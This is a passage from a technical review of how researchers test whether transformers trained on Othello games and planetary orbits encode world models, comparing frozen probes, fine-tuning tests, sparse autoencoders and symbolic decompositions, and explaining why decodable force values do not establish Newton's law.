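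One reason may be that D-IB treats all states as equally different. It therefore penalizes a network that represents a board square by square, because such a network will tend to give similar boards similar labels, even though this is sensible for most questions about Othello.

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba to output the whole board. It often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the true one. They suspected that networks group together boards with the same legal moves, and tested this by computing D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for the first group and 0.63 for the second. All five networks showed the same pattern, on both Othello and the lattice.

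Training only to predict the next move could well produce such a grouping. But boards with the same legal moves may also be more alike in other ways. On the five-position line, the three middle positions allow the same moves and are 1.3 steps apart on average, while pairs with different legal moves average 2.3 steps apart. A network that simply treated nearby positions alike would show the same gap.

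Frozen probes give more favorable results on Othello. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that linear probes on a transformer trained on Othello games identified the contents of squares with 99.4 per cent accuracy. When the researchers removed the directions the probes used and fitted new probes, accuracy fell to the 33 per cent expected from guessing, so the layer held no other linear copy of the board. These results are compatible with Mamba's faulty boards, because 99.4 per cent accuracy per square would make all 64 squares correct only 68 per cent of the time if errors were independent.

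*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on such probes alone. It compares the direction that most changes a board probe's output with the direction that most changes the predicted next move, and finds them almost perpendicular. It also finds that training a network jointly with a board probe barely reduced its illegal moves. The paper infers that the probe and the move predictor rely on separate parts of the activation. However, it compares them at the point where the network produces its move, and an earlier layer could already have computed the move from the board by then.

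### Orbits and forces

An orbit's state is six numbers: two masses, a relative position and a relative velocity. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of their transformer, each on 100 values of a different random weighted sum of those numbers. They compared the copies with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. If the transformer generalized by state, its copies would make similar predictions for inputs where the oracle's predictions are similar. Instead, they often made different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state, and similar ones for orbits in very different states.

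They also tried two easier versions. In one, a transformer trained on ten million two-body systems with comparable masses gave nearly identical results. In the other, every test orbit already had two labelled points, which should have helped with constant quantities such as mass, but the scores were still poor.

The best-known result comes from Vafa and colleagues, who fine-tuned the transformer on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force vector at 1 per cent of the points on each orbit. Its force predictions at the other points were badly wrong. A nearest-neighbor method given the true state and the same number of labels predicted the forces well, so the labels were enough for a learner that already had the state.

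The forces on each orbit were scaled to a maximum length of 1, so the masses cancel and the length of the force vectors hardly matters. On Earth's orbit, it varies by less than 7 per cent. The transformer therefore failed at a task that required little more than predicting the direction of the sun. However, it had fewer than 100 labels in total for adjusting 109 million weights over 10,000 updates.

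For force magnitude, Vafa and colleagues used about 9,000 varied systems, and the fine-tuned network's predictions implied a different law for each sample of test systems. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, but the force on it is proportional to that mass, and the masses in the data span a factor of 10,000. No network could therefore work out the size of the force from the path alone. They partly addressed this problem by adding two labelled points from every test orbit to the training set. Those points are enough in principle, but the transformer had to memorize them and match them to the right orbit, while the oracle received the masses directly. Some of the failure may come from this difference.

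### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

Internò and colleagues repeated the force experiment and compared several ways of extracting force. They scored each on 50 out-of-distribution test sets:

| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on frozen activations | 0.91 | 25% |
| Nonlinear probe on frozen activations | 0.88 | 23% |
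| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

They conclude that the original network had encoded the force and that fine-tuning overwrote it. A new output layer starts with random weights, so the first corrections it sends back through the network are mostly noise. These corrections can damage useful features before the output layer learns to use them.

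To look for the damage, Internò and colleagues compared the network before and after fine-tuning. Weights changed by less than 2 per cent in the early blocks and by around 10 per cent in the deeper ones. The similarity between the two versions' activations, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed close to 1 in the early blocks but fell below 0.2 in the deep ones. Among the 20 per cent of units whose weights had changed most, they then found the one that correlated best with each physical quantity. The best correlation dropped by about 0.15 for speed and for distance from the sun, but did not drop for mass.

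A drop of 0.15 in the best single unit is too little evidence to call the speed or the distance "erased", because a weighted sum of many units might still give either one. A more direct test would be to fit a new linear probe for force to the fine-tuned network's activations. If that probe still reached 0.9, the information would have survived and the problem would be in the new output layer.

They attribute the damage to fine-tuning data that were too narrow. Every star in the data has a mass of exactly 1, whereas the original training covered a wide range, so the network could discard what it no longer needed. The mass is always 1 because Vafa and colleagues took their force vectors from the solar system, where the only star is the sun. The criticism doesn't apply to Vafa and colleagues' force-magnitude experiment, which used stars of 0.5 to 5 solar masses and also failed. The explanation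 is also inconsistent about mass. According to the main text, the network keeps mass as a shortcut, but according to an appendix, it stops tracking mass because the mass is constant. A constant star mass couldn't work as a shortcut, because it can't help predict anything that varies.

The narrow fine-tuning data matter more for the comparison in the table. Internò and colleagues list 10,000 trajectories for fitting the probe, but they fine-tuned the whole network on a small dataset with one star mass. The gap between 0.91 and 0.05 therefore reflects differences in training data as well as method. A frozen probe fitted to fewer than 100 solar-system labels might also do badly on unfamiliar systems.

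The result for the last layer points the same way. Last-layer fine-tuning normally leaves everything before the final layer untouched, so it can't have erased physics from the deep blocks, yet the correlation was only 0.65. Part of the gap must have another source, such as the layer from which the method reads or the data used to train it. (They also picked the probe's layer by its score on the 50 test sets, which favors the probe slightly.)

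Even taken at face value, a correlation of 0.91 (an R² of at most 0.83) falls short of recovering Newton's law, because the average error is a quarter of the true force. On the real planets, the probe's correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus. For Uranus it stayed near 0.8, but the probe's estimate of the force's size was off by about 70 per cent.

### When fine-tuning hides a failure

Conversely, fine-tuning can make a bad network look good. Internò and colleagues demonstrated this with networks trained to predict simulated supernova explosions. None of the networks predicted the next state well, and no linear probe on their frozen activations reached a correlation above about 0.2 with the gas's internal energy. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71 and cut the average error from 140 to 18 per cent. The networks evidently learned to compute energy during fine-tuning, since they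 showed little sign of it when frozen.

This is a sound objection to treating accuracy after fine-tuning as evidence of prior knowledge. Vafa and colleagues partly guard against it by using very few examples and fine-tuning untrained networks as a comparison. The objection also can't explain their orbit result, where fine-tuning made the network look worse.

One of the frozen probes' apparent successes in the same experiments is weaker than it looks. In a simulation of turbulent gas, the internal energy at each point is 1.5 times the pressure, and pressure is one of the network's inputs. The frozen probe applied one shared formula at every point and added up the results, reaching a correlation of 0.83. The baseline on raw inputs reached only 0.32, but it had to fit a separate multiplier to every value in the grid. With the shared formula, the raw pressure would have given the current energy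 exactly. The baseline's low score therefore reflects its design more than what the network added.

### If good prediction guarantees decodability

Internò and colleagues also argue mathematically that a network that predicts well should encode physical quantities linearly. Suppose the network predicts the next state x by adding an update to the current one, with an average squared error of ε. They derive

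average squared probe error ≤ C₁ε + C₂K² Var(x) + a small term for the time step

where C₁ and C₂ are constants and Var(x) is the spread of the states. K measures curvature, meaning how quickly the quantity's slope changes from one state to another.

The reasoning has two steps. First, to predict the next state, the network must encode the change in state, which is assumed to be approximately a weighted sum of activations. Second, over a short step, multiplying the change in state by a physical quantity's slope gives the change in that quantity. However, a linear probe has to use one average slope everywhere, and the curvature term accounts for the resulting error.

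For a quantity with no curvature, such as the momentum of a body of fixed mass, the middle term vanishes, and accurate prediction guarantees a good probe score. A successful probe then adds almost no information beyond the prediction error. If the bound is strong, it weakens the probe results that Internò and colleagues use it to support.

Force escapes this problem because the bound is so weak for it. In units where GM = 1, the slope of 1/r² changes at a rate of 6/r⁴, which is 6 at a distance of 1 and about 740 at a distance of 0.3. The bound uses the largest value and squares it, and so permits errors far bigger than the forces themselves. It can't have guaranteed the correlation of 0.91, which remains a finding about the network that needs its own explanation. (The bound also covers the change in a quantity over one step, whereas the probes predicted the quantity's value.)

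A force probe can also succeed by taking differences between successive positions, as in Liu and colleagues' short-context network, but that is less likely here. With weekly positions in bins 0.014 AU wide, an error of one bin in a single position changes the implied acceleration by about 39 AU per year squared, which is as large as Earth's acceleration towards the sun. Unless the network tracks positions much more precisely than its tokens record them, the probe must be using something closer to a function of distance.

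That counts in favor of Internò and colleagues. However, the comparison lacks an untrained transformer. The raw input scored 0.45, so the network's layers made force easier to extract, but random layers can do some of that too.

### A second group tests force learning

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou and colleagues ran both fine-tuning tests and frozen probes on orbit transformers of about the same size, and their results don't fully support either side. They trained the networks on 100,000 single-planet systems, compared with Vafa and colleagues' ten million, and varied what the networks learned besides predicting the next position.

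For the fine-tuning test, they gave each network a new linear output layer and updated all its weights 1,000 times. The data were the orbits of the eight planets at two time intervals. Each orbit had 25 force labels for fitting and 424 for testing. Their main score is the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

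The plain transformer averaged 0.34. The best of nine versions averaged 0.54 and beat the plain one on 13 of the 16 orbits. It received positions relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its own activations for a planet would change as the planet moved. When the star's mass was doubled, without further fitting, this version averaged 0.41 and the plain one averaged 0.27. So what a network learns during pretraining can make force easier to learn later, although each version was trained only once.

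A baseline does not necessarily score low on this measure. At the shorter interval, the data cover about 9.4 years, in which Neptune completes only a seventeenth of its orbit, so one fixed arrow points in almost exactly the right direction throughout. A calculation from the planets' periods, which is not in the paper, suggests that the best fixed arrow for each orbit would average about 0.26 over the 16 cases, not far below the plain transformer's 0.34. Christou and colleagues found the same problem in a separate check on networks trained with force labels. On one elongated orbit, a constant arrow scored 0.39 and the networks' predictions scored 0.37.

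The ranking also depends on how errors are scored. When squared errors were pooled over all orbits, the plain network did better than the version with the best directions, at 0.45 against 0.66. When each orbit was scored separately and the scores were averaged, the plain network did much worse, at 112 against 20. Pooling gives more weight to orbits with larger true forces, such as that of massive Jupiter. Predicting no force would score 1, far below both averages, so both networks badly overestimated the force on some orbits.

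Their frozen probes almost completely failed. On four of the versions, linear probes for acceleration had direction scores of about 0.2 and normalized errors of 0.987 to 0.994, where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. After fine-tuning, all four had higher direction scores, between 0.25 and 0.54. Internò and colleagues found the reverse. The two tests are not directly comparable, because the probes had to generalize to new systems, while the fine-tuned networks filled in missing points on orbits they had already seen. Still, a fine-tuned network does not always do worse on force than a frozen probe would suggest.

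Better forecasting also did not lead to better force learning. Adding angular momentum as a training target cut the average squared error of long forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14 in five training runs, but the direction score in the force test was 0.29 with or without the added target. However, the sun is about 100 times heavier than any star in Christou and colleagues' training data, so its planets moved roughly ten times faster than training planets at the same distances. Weak results on such orbits may reflect these unfamiliar speeds as much as a failure to learn the physics.

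### Stored force and usable force

The disagreement is partly about what a world model is for. Vafa and colleagues want a network to reuse what it has learned on new tasks, so by their standard a network that must relearn which way gravity points has not made the step from Kepler to Newton. Their test also does not depend on how a network stores the state, because it is based only on whether two inputs share a state. Probes for Othello, by contrast, gave different results depending on whether the researchers described pieces as black and white or by whose turn it was.

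A fine-tuning test measures a network together with an optimizer, a dataset and a new output layer, so a network could encode force correctly and still fail because gradient descent found an easier way to fit a few dozen labels. Vafa and colleagues checked some of these choices on Othello. When they increased the number of updates from 10 to 500, the transformer's R-IB fell only from 0.78 to 0.71, and its D-IB rose from 0.59 to 0.63. If long fine-tuning steadily destroyed a representation of the board, both scores should have dropped. The check doesn't rule out damage in the first few updates, and it doesn't cover orbits.

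A frozen probe avoids this uncertainty because the network doesn't change. It is the better test of whether training on orbits produced an encoding of force, provided that it outperforms probes on the raw input and on an untrained network. But a good score doesn't show that the network can use that encoding on a new problem. A linear probe could predict force with a correlation of 0.91 from a transformer that, after fine-tuning, predicts forces in the wrong direction.

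Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Internò and colleagues. An experiment could settle much of the dispute by using the same labelled orbits for a frozen probe and for full fine-tuning, on both a trained and an untrained transformer. Fitting the new output layer before updating the other weights would reduce the damage from its random initialization. If the fine-tuned network then predicted force well on new systems, the original failure would look like an artifact of the procedure. If it still failed, but a new probe could recover force from its activations, the network would encode force without generalizing from it.

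## Why a probe needs its hypothesis in advance

Frozen probes and fine-tuning tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the same orbit transformer, but both rely on force values supplied by a physicist. Someone must choose a quantity before computing a probe's target values. The fit then shows whether that quantity is decodable, but a failed fit doesn't show what to try next.

A researcher can't work out which quantity to probe for from the activations alone. Any list of 768 multipliers defines a quantity, the weighted sum of the activation's 768 components, and a linear probe for that quantity has an R² of exactly 1. There are infinitely many such lists, and a perfect score doesn't distinguish the few that define a physically meaningful quantity from the rest.

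Belinkov counts this among the basic limits of probing. Researchers can probe only for properties that they can label, which in language research has often meant properties with existing annotated data, much of it in English. They also tend to pick properties that already seem relevant to the task, which can bias their conclusions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that probing finds concepts researchers were already looking for and doesn't reveal unexpected ones. The paper extends this criticism to contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction separating true statements from false ones without using truth labels, because the experimenter still has to build a dataset with clear positive and negative cases.

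A sensible list of candidate features to probe for can omit the ones a network uses. A small transformer learned modular addition, in which totals wrap around like the hours on a clock. It used a Fourier transform, which turns numbers into waves, where a person might add the numbers and carry. Researchers understood this only in retrospect, and few would have thought to probe for the sine and cosine of an integer.

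### The Othello board in two sets of coordinates

The best-documented case of a probe with the wrong labels comes from Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, each given only as a list of the squares played. The network's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorized games can't explain this, because a new network trained without any games that began with one particular opening move of the four possible, about a quarter of all games, still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

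They then fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of 47 per cent. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4 per cent at every layer, not much better than the 26.7 per cent on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent, but stayed above 25 per cent on an untrained network. Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but in a form that appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

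*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same trained network but labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs").

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
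| Linear | mine, theirs, empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra explains the pattern. For an occupied square, let s be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs. Let p be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. With black as +1 and white as −1, the color of the disc is

color = s × p

Suppose a layer stores s and p, and all four combinations are equally common. When s is +1, the disc is equally likely to be black or white, and the same is true for every other value of s or p alone. The best weighted sum of s and p therefore predicts color with an R² of 0, while a probe for s on the same activations has an R² of 1. A nonlinear probe succeeds with either set of labels because its hidden layer can multiply s by p.

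The algebra also roughly predicts the linear probes' scores. A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the color of the rest would be wrong on half of the 47 per cent of squares that are occupied, for an error rate of 23.5 per cent. The two studies' best linear error rates for black and white were 20.4 and 25.0 per cent.

So the board was linearly encoded under one description but not another, although a player who knows whose turn it is can translate between them instantly. Fitting the probe only to positions with black to move would also have removed the problem, because p would then be constant.

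Nanda got the idea for the new labels from looking at individual units, not from a probe. Some units responded to one arrangement of colors on odd moves and to the reverse arrangement on even moves. In hindsight, the rules of the game also suggest these labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which also found the mine-and-theirs encoding, points out that legality depends only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. If you swap the color of every disc and the player to move, the legal moves stay the same.

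The linear probes that Nanda and colleagues trained were already 90.8 per cent accurate at the first layer, which suggests that much of the target takes little computation. They found attention heads that attend only to the mover's own earlier moves, or only to the opponent's. Such heads can record who placed each disc, which gives the wrong owner only for discs that now belong to the other player. A good baseline would therefore be a probe for ownership that ignores captures. The baseline they did report, a linear probe on an untrained network, is hard to use. Its accuracy was 34 to 37 per cent, lower than if it had always guessed "empty", so something was probably wrong with the fit.

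### What the interventions could and couldn't settle

Both groups edited the network's internal representation of the board and checked whether the moves it predicted were legal on the altered board. They took the network's top N predictions, where N is the number of legal moves, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until their nonlinear probe's output matched the altered square. Errors per case fell from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach. Memorized sequences cannot easily explain the result on unreachable boards. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" or "theirs" direction at each layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc.

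These results are strong because, as with the Manhattan edits, the expected outcome was fixed in advance, here by Othello's rules about legal moves. But the two edits worked about equally well, even though one group described the encoding as nonlinear and the other as linear. Gradient descent through the nonlinear probe can find the right direction for each position, pushing one way when black is to move and the opposite way when white is. An intervention can therefore confirm that a network uses information about the board without showing which description of the board is simplest.

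An experimenter who keeps relabeling the target until a linear probe succeeds can move the hard part of the computation out of the probe and into the labels. In the extreme case, the label is just a name for a weighted sum of activations. The Othello relabeling avoids this problem because it uses one extra bit, which records whose turn it is, and applies the same rule to all 64 squares.

### Ellipses that a force probe would miss

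If Liu and colleagues had probed their 100-position transformer only for force, they would have found an R² of about 0.9 and missed that the ellipse could be decoded with an R² of about 0.998.

Their results also depend on which quantities they used to describe the ellipse. Suppose a layer encodes exactly the two components of the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector. A linear probe for each component would have an R² of 1. Eccentricity is proportional to the length of that vector, and as with the magnitude of the force, a weighted sum of the components can't recover it. With orbits pointing in all directions, the best linear probe for eccentricity would have an R² of 0. An experimenter who probed only for eccentricity would wrongly report that the layer didn't encode how stretched the orbit was.

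Orbit size is a milder case. The energy of an orbit is proportional to −1/a, where a is the semi-major axis. If a is evenly spread from 0.5 to 2 units and a layer encodes 1/a perfectly, a linear probe for a scores only about 0.88. That is close to the 0.9 Liu and colleagues found for ellipse parameters in the two-position transformer. Some of the gap between the two networks could therefore come from probing for a when one of them encodes something nearer to 1/a. Probing for 1/a as well would test this.

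### Sixty probes and eight planets

If we probe for many quantities, with several versions of each, at every layer, the best score will be too high on average, even when each score is unbiased by itself.

Take a target that is constant along each orbit, such as eccentricity, and test probes for it on the eight planets of the solar system. An experimenter tries five versions of the target at each of 12 layers, which makes 60 probes. Suppose the network contains nothing relevant, so that the predictions are unrelated to the truth (and roughly normally distributed). A single probe then has a 5 per cent chance of a correlation above 0.62. If the 60 probes are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes 0.62 is

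1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

and the best of them typically reaches about 0.78. Reported without the other 59, it would look like a discovery.

Adding more orbits reduces the inflation, but sampling more points on each orbit doesn't, because the eccentricity is the same at every point. With 1,000 orbits, the best of 60 useless probes typically reaches only 0.07. The inflation is also smaller in practice than in this example, because neighboring layers hold similar activations, so the probes are not independent.

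Reporting only the highest-scoring layer can overstate real signals too. If a quantity has a true R² of 0.80 at all 12 layers, and each measurement is typically off by 0.02, the highest of the 12 will be about 0.83. A paper might then report that the quantity "peaks" at that layer, even though its true R² is the same at every layer.

The remedy is to fit every probe on one set of orbits, pick the winner on a second, and report its score on a third. In the example, the winning probe would again have only a 5 per cent chance of scoring above 0.62 on eight new planets. Nanda and colleagues split their data this way, with 3.5 million games for fitting, 512 for deciding when to stop training, and 1,000 for the final test. If there are too few data to split, the experimenter can shuffle the targets among the orbits many times, repeat the entire search after each shuffle, and compare the best real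 score with the best score from each shuffled search.

Repeating the entire search on an untrained network, as Bao did for the pendulum, is another safeguard.

None of this is necessary if the hypothesis is fixed first and tested with one probe at one layer, because there are no other results to select from. But whether the test data helped to choose the hypothesis matters more than when it was chosen. The idea of "mine" and "theirs" came after much study of the network's internals. It then raised a linear probe's accuracy from 75.0 to 99.6 per cent on games not used to fit the probe, a far larger gain than selection among a few labelings could produce.

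### A hypothesis from probability theory

Theory can give a probe a target that nobody would have guessed, before anyone looks at the network. Suppose a machine with hidden states generates a sequence by emitting symbols and moving between states at random. The best possible predictor has to keep track of how likely each hidden state is, given the symbols so far. These probabilities are the belief state, and Bayes' rule determines how they change.

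For example, let state A emit a 1 with probability 0.8 and state B with probability 0.2, and let the machine switch states with probability 0.1 after each symbol. Start with A and B equally likely. After a 1, the probability of A rises to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Allowing for a possible switch, the probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second 1 would raise it to 0.84, and a 0 instead would lower it to 0.43.

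With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and for some machines the points that can occur form a fractal. In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained transformers on the symbols alone, then fitted a linear map from activations to the beliefs. The map recovered the predicted fractal. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites this result as evidence that transformers trained on such processes represent the belief state linearly.

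The test is strong because the theory leaves the experimenter little to choose. The machine determines the target, and a fractal is an unlikely shape to match by luck. But a probe can still score well when the network doesn't compute the belief separately, much as a probe can recover force from an accurate next position. In the two-state example, the probability that the next symbol is a 1 equals 0.2 + 0.6 × (probability of A), so a probe can recover the belief from an accurate prediction of the next symbol. A harder test uses beliefs that give the same probabilities for the next symbol but different ones for later symbols. Shai and colleagues report that the beliefs they decoded carry information about symbols beyond the next one.

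The method requires knowing the process that generates the data, and nobody knows that process for ordinary text. It is known for orbits, but the theory is less informative there. Two exact positions determine the planet's state, so an ideal predictor's belief is a single point, and the theory doesn't specify whether a network should represent that point by position and velocity or by the shape of the ellipse. If the positions were noisy, an ideal predictor would track a spread of possible states that narrows as the context grows, and the width of that spread would be a new target for a probe.

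### Sparse autoencoders

Other methods search activations without being given a target. The most popular is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation x from a few items in a long list of directions:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each direction d is a feature, the number f in front of it measures how strongly the feature is active, and b is a constant. Training minimizes the error in reconstructing the activation plus a penalty on the sum of the f's, so most of them are zero for any one input. There are usually more features than numbers in the activation, on the theory that networks encode many concepts but only a few apply at a time.

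In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 autoencoders on a chess transformer and more than 500 on the Othello transformer. Many features only detected surface details, such as whether a certain symbol was in the input. Others matched the state of the game, even though the autoencoders were given no labels for knights or threats. One fired when the player to move had a knight on f3, another when a rook threatened a queen anywhere on the board, and a third when a move answered a check by creating a pin.

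To measure how good an autoencoder was, though, they needed a list of properties it should find. For chess, the list had an entry for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, plus strategic properties they chose from their knowledge of the game. They acknowledge that their scores are "sensitive to researcher preconceptions".

Cao and colleagues list Othello's board properties by black and white discs, although their example of the knight on f3 defines ownership by the player to move. A feature that fired exactly when a square held one of the mover's discs would be right only about half the time as a detector of black, so a perfect feature would count as a failure under their list. A low score can therefore come from the autoencoder or from the list. They cite a 2024 report by Huben and colleagues in which, according to its title, autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board-state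 features in the Othello network. Linear probes had decoded nearly the whole board from that kind of network, so the information was there.

Selection also affects the scores that Karvonen and colleagues report. For coverage, they take the feature from the whole list that best detects each property. For their other main score, which measures how well the features rebuild the board, they sensibly choose features on 1,000 games and test them on another 1,000. But their formula then picks the best firing threshold separately for each test board, which still inflates the score somewhat.

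Cao and colleagues used autoencoders to look for illegal moves in Othello games. Their detector needs no labels, because it only measures the distance between the network's activations at consecutive moves and compares it with the usual distance. It scored a random illegal move higher than a random legal one about 68 per cent of the time (chance is 50). They then ran it on the features of eight kinds of autoencoder, and the best kind reached about 75 per cent. If they chose the best kind using the same games they scored it on, 75 is probably a slight overestimate.

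Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that disappointing results with sparse autoencoders come mostly from using them to act on known concepts, and that their strength is finding unknown ones. This is reasonable, since a probe with good labels is hard to beat when the concept is known. But an autoencoder can still miss a lot that matters to the model's predictions. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment that replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from 16 million features, which made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

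The sparsity penalty is itself a guess that each feature in the network is absent most of the time, and for orbits that guess looks like a poor one. A force always acts on a planet, and the planet's orbit always has a size, whereas a chessboard usually has no knight on f3. A sparse autoencoder might split force into pieces, with one feature for a strong pull to the left and another for a weak pull upward, and a physicist would have to notice that the pieces belonged together.

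### Putting a name to a feature

A feature starts as a direction with no label. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) describes the usual next step for image classifiers, in which the software shows representative images and users identify and name the concepts. In the method the paper works through, the user also chooses the number of concepts beforehand.

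Sharkey and colleagues list several ways naming can go wrong. People may read their own concepts into a network that uses unfamiliar ones. Annotators have given very different meanings to the same directions in the language model BERT, depending on which dataset the examples came from. Even arbitrary directions often get a plausible explanation.

Features in an orbit transformer would be especially hard to name. Suppose a feature is most active when the planet is near the sun. There the force is strong, the planet is moving fast, and its direction is changing quickly, so the examples alone can't show which of these the feature represents. To choose between them, a researcher would compute each quantity and see which one tracks the feature best on new orbits, especially orbits where the quantities differ most in how they change. This is another probe, except that it predicts the feature from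 the quantity, and it too can only test quantities the researcher has thought of. The search still helps, because it cuts an endless list of possible targets to a short one.

### Counting the variables in a video

Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, asked the more basic question of how many numbers it takes to describe a moving system. They trained a network to compress video frames into a list of numbers and predict the next frames from it. They then used a geometric method to estimate how many independent directions these lists vary in. A second network compressed each list to that many numbers, which serve as the state variables.

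The reported number of variables is four for a rigid double pendulum (two angles and two angular velocities) and six for an elastic one, where the arm's length and its rate of change also matter. Both counts are correct, even though the method received no angles or velocities as labels.

Later groups that reran the method got less tidy numbers. In *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024), the method estimated 3.52 for the double pendulum, which rounds to the correct 4, and 4.46 for the elastic double pendulum, well short of the correct 6. *Physics-informed Discovery of State Variables in Second-Order and Hamiltonian Systems* (2024) gives an estimate of 4.71 for the double pendulum and records it as 4, though someone who didn't already know the answer would have rounded it to 5.

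Knowing the correct number of variables also doesn't determine what they are. Chen and colleagues point out that the set is not unique, since any reversible mixing of the four numbers describes the pendulum equally well. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) found that variables learned this way were highly disorganized unless the researchers required them to change smoothly, in which case they followed coherent paths. Smoothness is a sensible requirement for a physical quantity, but it is a human preference that the experimenters bring to the search.

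The count cannot distinguish Newton's description from Kepler's, because the state of a planet moving in a plane around a fixed sun takes four numbers in either one. Even a perfect version of the method would return four for both of Liu and colleagues' transformers. *From Observation to Insight* (2026), a review of attempts to automate scientific discovery, concludes that existing methods have supplied some of the ingredients for finding explanatory variables but have not fully solved the problem.

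### Testing a proposed structure with DISCOVER

DISCOVER goes further than a probe in one respect, because it tries to replace a network's whole internal description of an input with a formula. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, assume that the network stores items ("fillers") together with their positions ("roles"). Each filler has a list of numbers f and each role a list r, and the formula is

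activation ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. In the simplest case, the letters A, B and C have the values 1, 2 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The pair CA is then 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1). The pair AC is (1, 3), so the sum still shows which letter came first.

They fitted this formula to networks that reverse a list of letters, fed its output to the rest of the network in place of the real activation, and counted how often the whole list still came out correctly reversed. The result depended on how they defined a "role". Counting positions from the left did poorly, counting from the right worked nearly perfectly, and using both counts together succeeded at least 99.98 per cent of the time in all ten networks. As with black and white in Othello, a reasonable description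 failed on a network where a closely related one succeeded.

DISCOVER requires the experimenter to propose the roles, as McCoy and colleagues say, so it isn't a label-free search. They mention a 2020 version by Soulos and colleagues that learns the roles itself, but they chose the supervised version to study how networks represent structure, separately from the harder problem of which features networks represent.

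A hypothesis stated in advance can turn out to be wrong. In tests of how seven language models encode a complete sentence, roles based on grammar did consistently worse than roles based on word order. Having more roles didn't guarantee success. Describing each letter by its two neighbors gives 729 possible roles, but it performed worse than counting the letter's position from both ends, which gives 21.

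The method also passes a demanding intervention test. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues subtracted the formula's term for "polite" describing the object of a sentence and added its term for "polite" describing the subject. The model then responded as if the word had moved. Across 31 types of edit in arithmetic, logic, code and language, the output changed as intended about 90 per cent of the time.

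A good fit doesn't show that the network uses the proposed roles. The two-way count includes the count from the left, so it can imitate a network that uses only the left-hand count by ignoring the other half. McCoy and colleagues suggest trimming a successful description until any further cut makes the fit worse, but they leave that for later work. Until someone does it, a good fit shows only that the description is rich enough to reproduce the network's behavior, and a simpler one may do just as well.

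## The difference between encoding a quantity and encoding a law

A quantity read from a network is a set of values, one for each input, whether a researcher proposed the quantity or an automated search found it. Newton's law, by contrast, is a rule that gives the force between any two masses at any distance, including combinations that appear in no dataset. The claim that a transformer trained on orbits has learned gravity could mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

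| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The value of the force is decodable | A held-out probe score well above the scores for the raw input and an untrained network |
| The network computes force from distance and mass | Edits to distance or mass that move the predicted position by the amount the law gives |
| One mechanism does this in every case | A single edit that changes the force correctly on all orbits, including unfamiliar ones |
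| The network or a tool outputs the formula | A written formula that holds on cases not used to find it |

The claims are partly independent. A language model, for instance, can print Newton's formula from memory without using it to predict anything.

### Why correct values don't determine a law

Suppose every planet in a dataset stays between 0.9 and 1.1 units from a sun with GM = 1, with distances spread evenly over that range. The straight line that best fits the true force, 1/r², is

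force ≈ 3.03 − 2.02r

The line has an R² of 0.994 and is never wrong by more than about 2.3 per cent over the range it was fitted to. But at r = 2 the true force is 0.25 and the line gives −1.01, which would mean that the sun pushes the planet away.

A linear probe can compute this line from r alone. On these orbits, a probe for force would therefore score 0.994 on a network that encoded only the planet's distance and had no rule for force. A higher score wouldn't show that the network had the correct rule either. An exponential curve fitted to the same range has an R² above 0.999, but at r = 2 it gives a force of about 0.13, roughly half the true value.

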